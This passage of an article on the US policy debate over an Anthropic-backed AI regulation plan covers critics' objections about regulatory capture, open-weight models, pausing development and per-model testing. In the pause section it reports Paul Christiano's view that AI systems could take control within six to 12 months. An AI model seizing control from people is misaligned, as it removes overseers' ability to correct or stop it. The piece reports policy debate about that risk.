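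According to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company called Trump in August and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator because they too thought it would entrench the three leading laboratories. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay a month later.

Revenue thresholds partly address the objection. SB 53's main duties don't apply to a startup with $50 million in revenue, and the November plan concerns frontier models, which hardly any startup can afford to train. Anthropic also seems unlikely to capture a federal government that spent much of 2026 trying to punish it. But the critics are right about open weights. A law that blocks dangerous releases would most restrict open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or recall. Those models are also Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so the same rule could protect both the public and Anthropic.

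Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is somewhat unfair, since the June plan included protections against favoritism, but it is still a strong objection in a country whose government blacklisted a company for refusing a contract term. A regulator also becomes another keeper of these systems, with its own motives. Courts, published standards and a narrow list of risks would reduce the danger, but they would also slow the regulator down.

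### Critics who want more

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also called for a pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within six to 12 months. If he is right, a law that takes a year to pass and then imposes a 90-day wait would do almost nothing to prevent that.

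Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue against judging models one at a time. They say nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model will do, so a regulator may end up approving companies that carry on as dangerously as before. The inconclusive tests on Astra support this argument. It is weaker against the speed limit, which applies to every new frontier model whether or not it passes a test.

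Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would give authoritarian states the lead and delay great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. Inspectors could check a pause, which would ban all large training runs, more easily than pacing, which would limit what the resulting models do. But a pause would require far more of each government, and any country that cheated would gain more.

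Even the milder plan would be hard to enact. Democrats won control of the new Congress in November, but Trump can veto whatever it passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic will fight for its own proposal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. That bill would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei has now promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and then publicly ask Anthropic whether it supports the bill.
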